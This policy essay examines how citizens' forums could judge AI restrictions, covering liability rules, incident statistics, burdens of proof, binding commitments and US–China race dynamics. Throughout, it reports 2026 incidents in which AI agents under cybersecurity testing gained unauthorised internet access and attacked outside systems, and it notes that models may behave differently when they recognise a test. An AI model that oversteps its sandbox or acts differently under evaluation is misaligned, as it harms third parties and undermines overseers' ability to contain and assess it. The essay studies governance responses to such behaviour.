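Several organisations may share responsibility for an incident even when everyone knows which model was involved. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found all three of its incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them partly to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company, Irregular, which left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet without either company noticing.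 Anthropic decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Before anyone knows who is to blame, a forum can still recommend rules for every developer, but it should wait for better evidence before judging a particular company. It could ask all companies that run such tests to search their records within a week and to warn any victims within a day of finding them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a first search can be quick. A complete search may take longer, since OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in October, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

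### Would withholding the model have helped?

Banning the release of new models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. OpenAI (2026) says the most capable model involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. Yet the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Members who took that literally could recommend tighter rules on release but no changes to internal testing.

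California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The usual legal test of causation, whether the harm would have happened anyway, works badly when several causes were each sufficient. If a fraudster uses three AI models, any of which could have done the work of the other two, each developer can truthfully tell a forum that withholding its model alone would not have prevented the fraud. If members accept all three arguments, they will restrict nothing, although restricting all three models might have stopped the crime. A forum's mandate should therefore cover all models with the relevant ability.

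Courts have found several ways around the difficulty:

- **Shifting the burden of proof.** In 1948 the Supreme Court of California considered two hunters who had carelessly fired towards a third man. He could not show whose shot had hit his eye, so the court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not done it.
- **Market shares.** In 1980 the same court let a woman sue makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although about 200 companies had made it and she could not identify the right one. Provided she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it had not made the pills.
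- **Strict liability.** Someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the resulting harm even if he took every reasonable care. The victim does not have to prove negligence, but still has to prove causation.
- **A single responsible party.** International treaties on nuclear accidents make a plant's operator liable even if a supplier contributed. An equivalent rule for AI would make the developer pay for a contractor's mistake.

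Market share is a poor basis for dividing damages among AI developers. Pills made to the same formula carry the same risk, so a company's share of sales roughly matches its share of the harm. But AI models differ in their safeguards. Suppose model A has 90 per cent of users and refuses 99 in 100 harmful requests, while model B has 10 per cent of users and refuses half. Out of 1,000 harmful requests spread evenly among users, A would answer 9 and B would answer 50. B would give about 85 per cent of the harmful answers, but its developer would pay only 10 per cent of the damages. Dividing damages in proportion to harmful answers would be fairer, but nobody has the records this requires for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

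American courts are already considering some of these theories. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, pleading strict liability among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's suit relies partly on public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Public nuisance may be easier to apply to AI because the state does not have to trace each victim's loss. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint, without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house.

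A forum can borrow from these rules, but deciding who should pay is different from deciding what to restrict. A developer may deserve to pay for a fraud that its model assisted, even though restricting that model would achieve little because criminals could download another. Conversely, a company that has harmed nobody may have a model so dangerous that waiting for the first victim would be reckless, particularly if the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

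### Did the restriction prevent anything?

A restriction that works can look unnecessary because the harm never happens, a problem often called the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the term in the 1980s, used it slightly differently, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who follows it. Both versions apply to AI, because each user of a restricted model loses some convenience and can't see any disaster the restriction prevented.

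The year 2000 computer bug is an example. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. This suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

Counting incidents is an obvious way to judge a restriction, but the numbers are usually too small. Suppose four serious incidents a year are normal and they occur independently. The probability of two or fewer in a year, with no restriction at all, is:

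e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.24

A year this quiet would therefore occur about 24 per cent of the time if the restriction did nothing, and about 68 per cent of the time if it halved the rate. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after one such year, be about 74 per cent confident that the restriction had worked. That is some evidence, but not much for a decision worth billions of dollars.

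Three years of data would provide clearer evidence. Without a restriction, the chance of six or fewer incidents in that time, half the normal 12, would be less than 5 per cent. But if a restriction truly halved the rate, the chance of seeing so few would be only about 61 per cent, so a useful measure could easily fail this test. Real incidents probably also come in clusters, because one flaw can affect many systems, and this makes quiet years more common than the calculation assumes. For a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance each year, the panel would learn almost nothing from a single quiet year.

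The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK explains that these were cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. By October the company was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so the total could rise without any new failures. If a restriction cut the actual number of incidents from four to two, but better monitoring let investigators find all of them instead of a quarter, the recorded number would rise from one to two.

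Late discoveries cause a similar problem. A panel that met on 1 July to review April to June 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach and Anthropic's earliest incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two more incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

### Choosing the indicators beforehand

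Supporters and opponents of a restriction can each interpret any result in their own favor. If incidents fall, supporters will say the restriction works, while opponents will say it is no longer needed. If incidents rise, supporters will want stricter rules, while opponents will say the existing ones have failed. A forum's mandate should therefore require members to choose the indicators at the start and write down what should follow from each result. Several indicators would be more informative than a count of disasters.

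| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per year | Actual harm | Numbers are small, and better searches increase them |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems per 100,000 test runs | How well containment works | A company can add many easy runs |
| Share of staged escapes that monitors catch | How well detection works | Staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones |
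| Days from discovery to warning the victim | How quickly a company responds | It leaves out incidents nobody has found |

Anthropic's review gives a rough baseline for the second indicator. Models gained unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it examined, or about 4 in 100,000. Chance alone could produce a figure from about 2 to 9 in 100,000, and the true uncertainty is greater because four of the six runs came from the same evaluation. With a similar number of runs, a later panel could detect a tenfold improvement but probably not a modest one. Delays are easier to judge because a panel can check whether a company met a three-day limit without estimating what would have happened under different rules. Anthropic took three days from discovery to warn the organisations it could reach, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 in the Medicare case.

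### Who has to prove what?

Putting the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to hand over their records, as does a restriction that lasts until specified evidence appears. Otherwise they may share little. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a state attorney general has this much trouble, a citizens' forum is unlikely to get more through voluntary requests. US drug regulation puts the burden on manufacturers, who since 1962 have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it.

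Developers can object that nobody can prove a model will never do harm. If the mandate is vague, members could treat a year without incidents as proof that the restriction works and an incident as proof that it is necessary, so no evidence could ever end the restriction. The prevention paradox makes this a serious objection, because a year without incidents looks the same whether the restriction prevented harm or was never needed.

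A company can meet the burden of proof if it is set as a specific, realistic failure rate. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 independent runs without a failure, so a company whose model did this could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was lower. Anthropic reviewed nearly five times as many runs in July. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean runs, and a forum that demanded much more than that would in effect be imposing a ban. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and even then they would be less convincing if the model could tell it was being tested.

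Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court, and a forum could assign the two to different parties. The developer would have to supply the records and pass the tests named in the mandate. The regulator would then need a specific reason, backed by evidence, to keep the restriction. This seems fairer than giving either side the whole burden. But if a step can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, the developer should have to meet both burdens. Some harmless models would stay closed as a result, and the forum should admit this when it makes the rule.

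A restriction must last long enough for the chosen indicators to provide evidence. If incidents average four a year without a restriction, about 37 per cent of 90-day periods will have none, so a panel should not lift a 90-day restriction just because no incidents have occurred. Staged escapes can produce results within weeks and are a better basis for short restrictions. Incident counts are more useful in a review after several years, and the panel should wait some months after the period ends so that incidents discovered late are included.

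Lifting a restriction in stages can also provide a comparison group. A regulator could restore a suspended function to half of the eligible organisations, chosen by lot, and compare them with the others for three months. This would show whether the function caused trouble for the organisations using it. The comparison would not work for a model that might attack anybody, because the organisations still waiting would be exposed too.

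### Reviewing an old decision

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three-quarters of participants thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a city paying for a precaution. In a separate group who were told that the flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, and telling participants to ignore hindsight made no significant difference.

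Both sides of the OpenAI dispute are speaking in hindsight. Bonta calls the attack foreseeable, and OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Either may be right, but the best evidence would be documents from before the attack in which someone described or dismissed the danger.

A reviewing panel needs a record made at the time, so whoever imposes or lifts a restriction should put the evidence, probability estimates and reasons in a sealed file. Later, an organiser could remove the names and give the panel that file along with files on similar decisions, including some that led to no harm. Members would judge each decision before learning the outcome. Keeping the outcome from them would be hard for a case as famous as Hugging Face, but easier for the many decisions that never make the news. Outside evaluators could check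 that the files were complete. In November OpenAI agreed to give four such evaluators access to some internal models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

When the panel decides whether a restriction should continue, it should use everything learned since the restriction was imposed, but it should judge the people who imposed it by what they knew at the time. If a forum correctly estimated that each of ten models had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and restricted them all, about nine would have proved harmless without the restrictions.

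## What would make companies and governments act on a forum's verdict?

Most forums only advise, so a forum can reach a sound verdict and change nothing. A sponsor can make a commitment beforehand, ranging from a promise to read the report to a law that gives the forum the decision.

### Degrees of binding force

The Democracy Levels framework, which Ovadya and colleagues modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, ranks commitments by how much control over a decision the sponsor gives up. At Level 0, the sponsor decides alone. At Level 1, a forum advises the sponsor; at Level 2, it makes a decision that the sponsor can veto; and at Level 3, its decision is binding. At Level 4, the sponsor also gives up control of the timing, so a forum meets automatically in certain circumstances, such as before a company deploys a new model. At Level 5, democratic bodies decide when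 and how to use forums.

| Commitment | What the sponsor must do | Level | Example | How the sponsor can still avoid acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Receive the report | 1 | Climate Assembly UK | Ignore it |
| Public reply | Answer with reasons | 1 | Ostbelgien, Belgium | Give poor reasons |
| Trigger for a vote | Put the forum's proposal to parliament or the voters | Roughly 2 | British Columbia, 2005 | Set a high bar for approval |
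| Condition of public contracts | Buy only from companies that meet the forum's terms | 3 for the government, 0 for the companies | A US proposal, untested | Companies can give up the contracts |
| Delegated power | Carry out the decision | 3, or 4 if the forum meets automatically | Michigan's redistricting commission | Change the law or go to court |

A duty to reply stays at Level 1 because the sponsor still makes the decision. Adding one sentence to the law would raise it to Level 2: the recommendation takes effect if the sponsor has not given a reasoned reply within 60 days.

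British Columbia's government promised a referendum on whatever electoral system its citizens' assembly proposed. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government had required 60 per cent. Michigan went further by giving citizens a power that the legislature cannot overrule. Under a 2018 constitutional amendment, a commission of 13 voters, chosen by lottery from a pool of applicants, draws the state's electoral districts. Courts can still overrule the commission, and in 2023 federal judges ordered it to redraw several districts around Detroit.

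Companies have no constitution that voters could amend. Ovadya and colleagues say an authority must be able to commit publicly to a forum's decisions, fit them into its operations, and bind itself to them technically or legally. OpenAI could commit publicly in a blog post, but it could withdraw the promise in another. If it wrote the promise into its published safety framework, breaking it might lead to a fine under California's SB 53. But the maximum fine of $1 million is less than nine hours' revenue from a model that earns $1 billion a year, and the company could revise the framework before breaking the promise.

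A firmer option would be a contract under which the company deposits money with an independent trustee and forfeits it if it releases a model against the forum's verdict. For the same model, a ten-week delay would hold up about $190 million, so the deposit would have to be at least roughly that large. An outside body could also hold one of the digital keys needed to put the model into service, so that the company could not deploy it alone. Neither arrangement is known to exist for a citizens' forum.

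### The French promise

In April 2019 President Macron promised to submit the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter" to a vote in parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. The convention's 150 members had to find fair ways to cut French emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text so that ministers could not dismiss the proposals as too vague. In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all of them except a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, a tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

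Most of the filtering came afterwards, when ministries rewrote the proposals and parliament amended them. The members had wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a train took less than four hours. The 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many of the routes. Macron also promised a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution, but the two chambers could not agree on the wording and the government dropped the plan.

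Estimates of how many of the proposals survived differ widely. Ministers claimed in 2021 to have acted, at least partly, on about 100. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted roughly 15 adopted unchanged (10 per cent), 55 altered or weakened (37 per cent) and 79 rejected (53 per cent). Ministers counted the flight rule as a success, while Reporterre classed it as weakened. Partial adoption does not explain the whole gap, since Reporterre's first two groups total only about 70. Ministers also counted spending in the budget and the economic recovery plan, which critics often thought too small to qualify. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account.

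Macron had promised something he could not deliver alone, because a president can send a text to parliament but cannot stop parliament from changing it. A useful promise about AI would cover only what the sponsor controls. For example, the commerce secretary could promise to publish the forum's conditions as a draft rule within 30 days. That is modest, but anyone could check whether it happened. A long list of proposals also makes it easy for a sponsor to adopt only the least demanding ones. Members who approve a release on six conditions should therefore say which of the six their approval depends on.

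When the convention ended, its members formed an association to defend their work, but 150 volunteers could not match the influence of permanent lobbies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and should look instead at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The French case gives that argument some support. Trade unions, parties and campaign groups still exist a year later, when a minister quietly weakens a proposal, and they can damage the minister politically for doing it.

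### A permanent council in Ostbelgien

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has about 80,000 people and a parliament of 25 members. In 2019 the parliament voted unanimously for a permanent system of citizen deliberation. A Citizens' Council has 24 members, who have usually taken part in an earlier assembly. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them are replaced every six months. The council chooses topics and convenes up to three citizens' assemblies a year, each with 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. Residents can suggest a topic by collecting 100 signatures.

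Assembly members present their recommendations to politicians in public. The responsible committee and minister must then say what they will do, justify each refusal, and meet the members again later to report on progress. The parliament can still reject every recommendation, but politicians cannot avoid an awkward subject by never convening a forum.

Ostbelgien's assemblies only advise, as at Level 1 of the Democracy Levels, yet citizens control when a forum meets, a power that appears in the framework only at Level 4. This combination would suit AI, because a standing council could have put OpenAI's decision to resume training on its agenda even if the company and the government preferred not to discuss it. The pressure to reply honestly would probably be weaker in a large country than in Ostbelgien, a community of 80,000 where a politician who gives a feeble excuse may run into the person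 who received it.

Governments also act faster on a verdict that suits them. In 2024 about 450 randomly selected people in Taiwan met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements that impersonated celebrities. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed on a package of measures and the rest could accept it, that several parties supported it, and that such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. The project was her own ministry's, and some of the fall may have had other causes, but legislators did act on the assembly's conclusions and imposed duties on the platforms. Few politicians wanted to defend scams, and much of the cost fell on foreign companies, whereas a pause in frontier training would have far richer domestic opponents.

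### Three proposals for AI

Landemore proposed her three-tier global consultation in August 2026. She would have preferred in-person assemblies around the world, which she had proposed with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), but she now doubts there is time to begin with them. No court would enforce the resulting AI constitution, so she relies on the consequences of refusing to take part, which would include exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power.

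Somebody would have to impose those penalties, and the United States and its companies control much of the computing power that others would be threatening to withhold. The threat might work against a small country or a minor developer, but it is much less likely to work against the United States, the government most able to stop a slowdown. Landemore's comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also suggests a long wait. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that made most of it binding law came into force in 1976.

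Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a quicker method that uses the US government's spending power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing, and choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values and rules a model should follow. Companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models trained on each one behave. Federal agencies would then buy only models that follow one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier thinks few would give up such lucrative business, and he expects private customers to prefer the same standard.

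The incentive may be weaker than he hopes. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's annual revenue was already more than $10 billion, so even if its contract had paid out in full in one year, it would have equalled at most 2 per cent of that revenue. Private customers could add much more pressure, but only if they followed the government's lead.

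The council also could not restrict much. It would choose how models behave, but not whether a company may train or release them. Its members could not draft a constitution or reject every candidate, and AI experts in government and industry would write the materials used to train the members. Congress could, however, use the purchasing rule differently, by telling agencies to buy only from developers that observe a forum's conditions on release, including for models they sell to other customers. A company that ignored the forum would then lose all its federal business, not just the sale of one model.

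The third proposal is to give citizens a formal place in UN talks. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by about 30 organisations, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart" of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is its interim secretariat. The talks it hopes to join began in Geneva in July 2026 with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI. A UN panel of 40 scientists supplies the evidence, and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). After Geneva the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

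The Dialogue cannot order a government to do anything, so citizens who advised it would be advising a body that can itself only advise. A place in the talks would at least give them a regular audience and give governments a reason to answer them publicly. There are also two precedents to build on, though neither had power over any state. A Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, took part in the 2021 UN climate talks, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe the creation of a successor that would start with climate change.

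### Is the race really a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang's September essay gives a global assembly a more ambitious purpose, as the witness that assures each side that the others are holding back. Landemore and Tang insist that the race is a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by racing whatever the others do. The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the payoffs to one country are:

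| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p, restraint pays 4p on average and racing pays 3. Restraint is better when:

4p > 3, or p > 75%

Landemore and Tang's argument is attractive because a witness could change a country's decision without any threat or payment. A country that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will race, although it would rather that both held back. If a witness raised that confidence to 80 per cent, the country would hold back too.

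Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival pays 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting military or commercial lead. Racing then pays 5p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + 2p, and restraint is better only when:

4p > 3 + 2p, or p > 150%

No probability can be that high, so restraint is never the better choice. Even a perfectly credible witness could not change the decision, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still get 5 from racing and only 4 from holding back. The argument fails whenever racing against a restrained rival yields more than 4, the value of joint restraint.

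Landemore and Tang think the payoff is lower than that, because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Whether they are right depends on how likely and how bad that ruin would be. Suppose victory is worth 6 if the AI is safe, and ruin is worth 0, the same as losing the race. Racing alone is then worth less than 4 only if the chance of ruin is above one in three. If ruin is much worse than losing, say −10, any chance above 12.5 per cent is enough. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A government that accepted his estimate could be in either game, depending on how much worse it considered extinction than defeat. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

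Companies' behaviour does not show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because players in both games are reluctant to go first. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that no company wants to slow down first, since it would lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. That looks like the policy of a company in a stag hunt, which would hold back as long as its rivals did, but OpenAI did not promise to keep its requirements if everyone else kept theirs.

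Governments have given less reason for optimism. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the slowdown, but only as far as America's lead over China allowed, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He argued that a wider lead would allow more caution and give more leverage over a future agreement. China's government could reasonably see the same policy as an attempt to win the AI race.

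Joint restraint might be worth less to China than to the United States. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 per cent, so China would remain behind if both stopped where they are.

Penalties can make cooperation possible when trust alone cannot. In the example where the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5, an expected penalty of 1.5 for racing brings the required confidence in the rival's restraint back to 75 per cent, and an expected penalty of 2 lowers it to 50 per cent. The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection, so a slowdown would need inspectors and somebody willing to punish violators, and an assembly fills neither role.

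### What would a citizen witness add?

Technical verification would look for forbidden training by checking chips, data centres and computing records. Suppose the United States is 60 per cent confident that China is keeping an agreement, and inspectors would catch 80 per cent of violations without ever raising a false alarm. If they find nothing, its confidence should rise to about 88 per cent:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

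That is well above the 75 per cent needed in the stag hunt, and no citizens took part. But suppose Washington also thought there was an even chance that someone had corrupted the inspectors, and that they would then give a clean report whatever they found. A clean report would raise its confidence only to 71 per cent, and it would race. If Washington put the chance of corruption at a fifth instead of a half, the same report would raise its confidence to 81 per cent and make restraint worthwhile.

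A citizen witness could therefore help if governments trusted the inspection technology but not the inspectors. Members chosen by lot have no career in the inspectorate to protect, and they would be hard to bribe before a rival knew who they were. But they would be poor at detecting a subtle fraud, which intelligence agencies would do better. Governments have also solved this problem without citizens. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah, so each side could rely on reports from its own people. AI companies would resist a similar exchange, because a rival's inspector could learn how to build a better model.

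An assembly has a better claim to decide what the inspectors should look for. Technical checks can show that a company used a certain amount of computing power, but not whether that amount is too dangerous. If the companies choose the limit, a rival may suspect them of choosing one that suits them. An assembly could recommend the limit instead, and could say publicly when a government broke a promise.

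The underlying technology may not be ready for either role. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who has advised the US government on AI risk, says that nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. He thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly only after an AI incident has killed people. If he is right, an assembly would have to finish its recommendations before the incident, because neither leader would wait for them afterwards.

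Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept the verdict of an independent global assembly. In 2025 a White House official told the UN that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States, so it would be unlikely to persuade the Senate. China has been friendlier to UN governance of AI and has some experience of deliberation. In 2005 the township of Zeguo used a deliberative poll to choose which local building projects to fund. Officials built the most popular ones, but they had also chosen the question. Beijing would have less control over a global assembly, and other governments would wonder whether its Chinese members felt free to criticise their own government.

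The precedents for cooperation are narrower. In November 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, in a shared statement that required no inspection or outside judge. They would more easily accept parallel national forums, each advising its own government on what risk to accept. The forums' conclusions could give negotiators a common starting point, although neither government would have to follow them.

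### When the sponsor is an AI company

Companies are easier to persuade to hold forums than governments are, but a company can fund a forum, write its mandate and decide afterwards which results to mention. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which public engagement becomes a token exercise. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam give a similar warning about governments in their essays for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They draw on the Obama administration and Singapore to argue that online participation can generate activity without influence unless an institution has committed itself to the results.

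Meta's history shows that a consultation may do little to constrain its sponsor. At a 2023 forum, the company asked citizens about chatbots and romantic relationships. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Consulting the public on a closely related subject had neither prevented the rule nor brought it to light. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford laboratory that ran the forum, treats the reporting as a reminder that small groups write such rules in private.

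A formal promise can also be empty. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on some policy changes, and the result was binding if 30 per cent of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against proposed changes that included abolishing the votes. The threshold was about 300 million, so the result was not binding, and Facebook adopted the changes.

Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, is similarly disappointed. The programme paid ten teams, selected from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public, but she writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. Also in 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic research model, which she reports was less biased in some areas than the standard one. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic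 later used one of these principles to train a model it released. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team wrote with advice from outside experts and Claude itself.

Supporters of company forums reply that these are early experiments and someone has to pay for them. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, argue that even imperfect exercises help an organisation learn to share power, and that sharing it voluntarily is better for a company than losing public trust or complying with hurried regulation. Companies can also point to changes they have made. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had revised parts of its rules for model behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people in several countries. A company can make such a change within weeks, whereas France took more than a year to turn the convention's proposals into a diluted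 climate law.

That is a fair defence of consulting people about how a chatbot should behave, where the company loses little by agreeing with them, but it is much weaker for restrictive measures. A simple test of any company forum is whether its members could have given an answer that would have cost the sponsor a lot of money. On the public record, no AI company has asked randomly chosen citizens whether to release a profitable model and promised to accept a refusal.

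Independent funding would remove one source of pressure on a forum. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already in the trust if it dislikes a ruling. The board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but on general policy it can only make recommendations, to which Meta must reply. An AI company could fund a forum in the same way and still keep control of the decisions that matter most to it.
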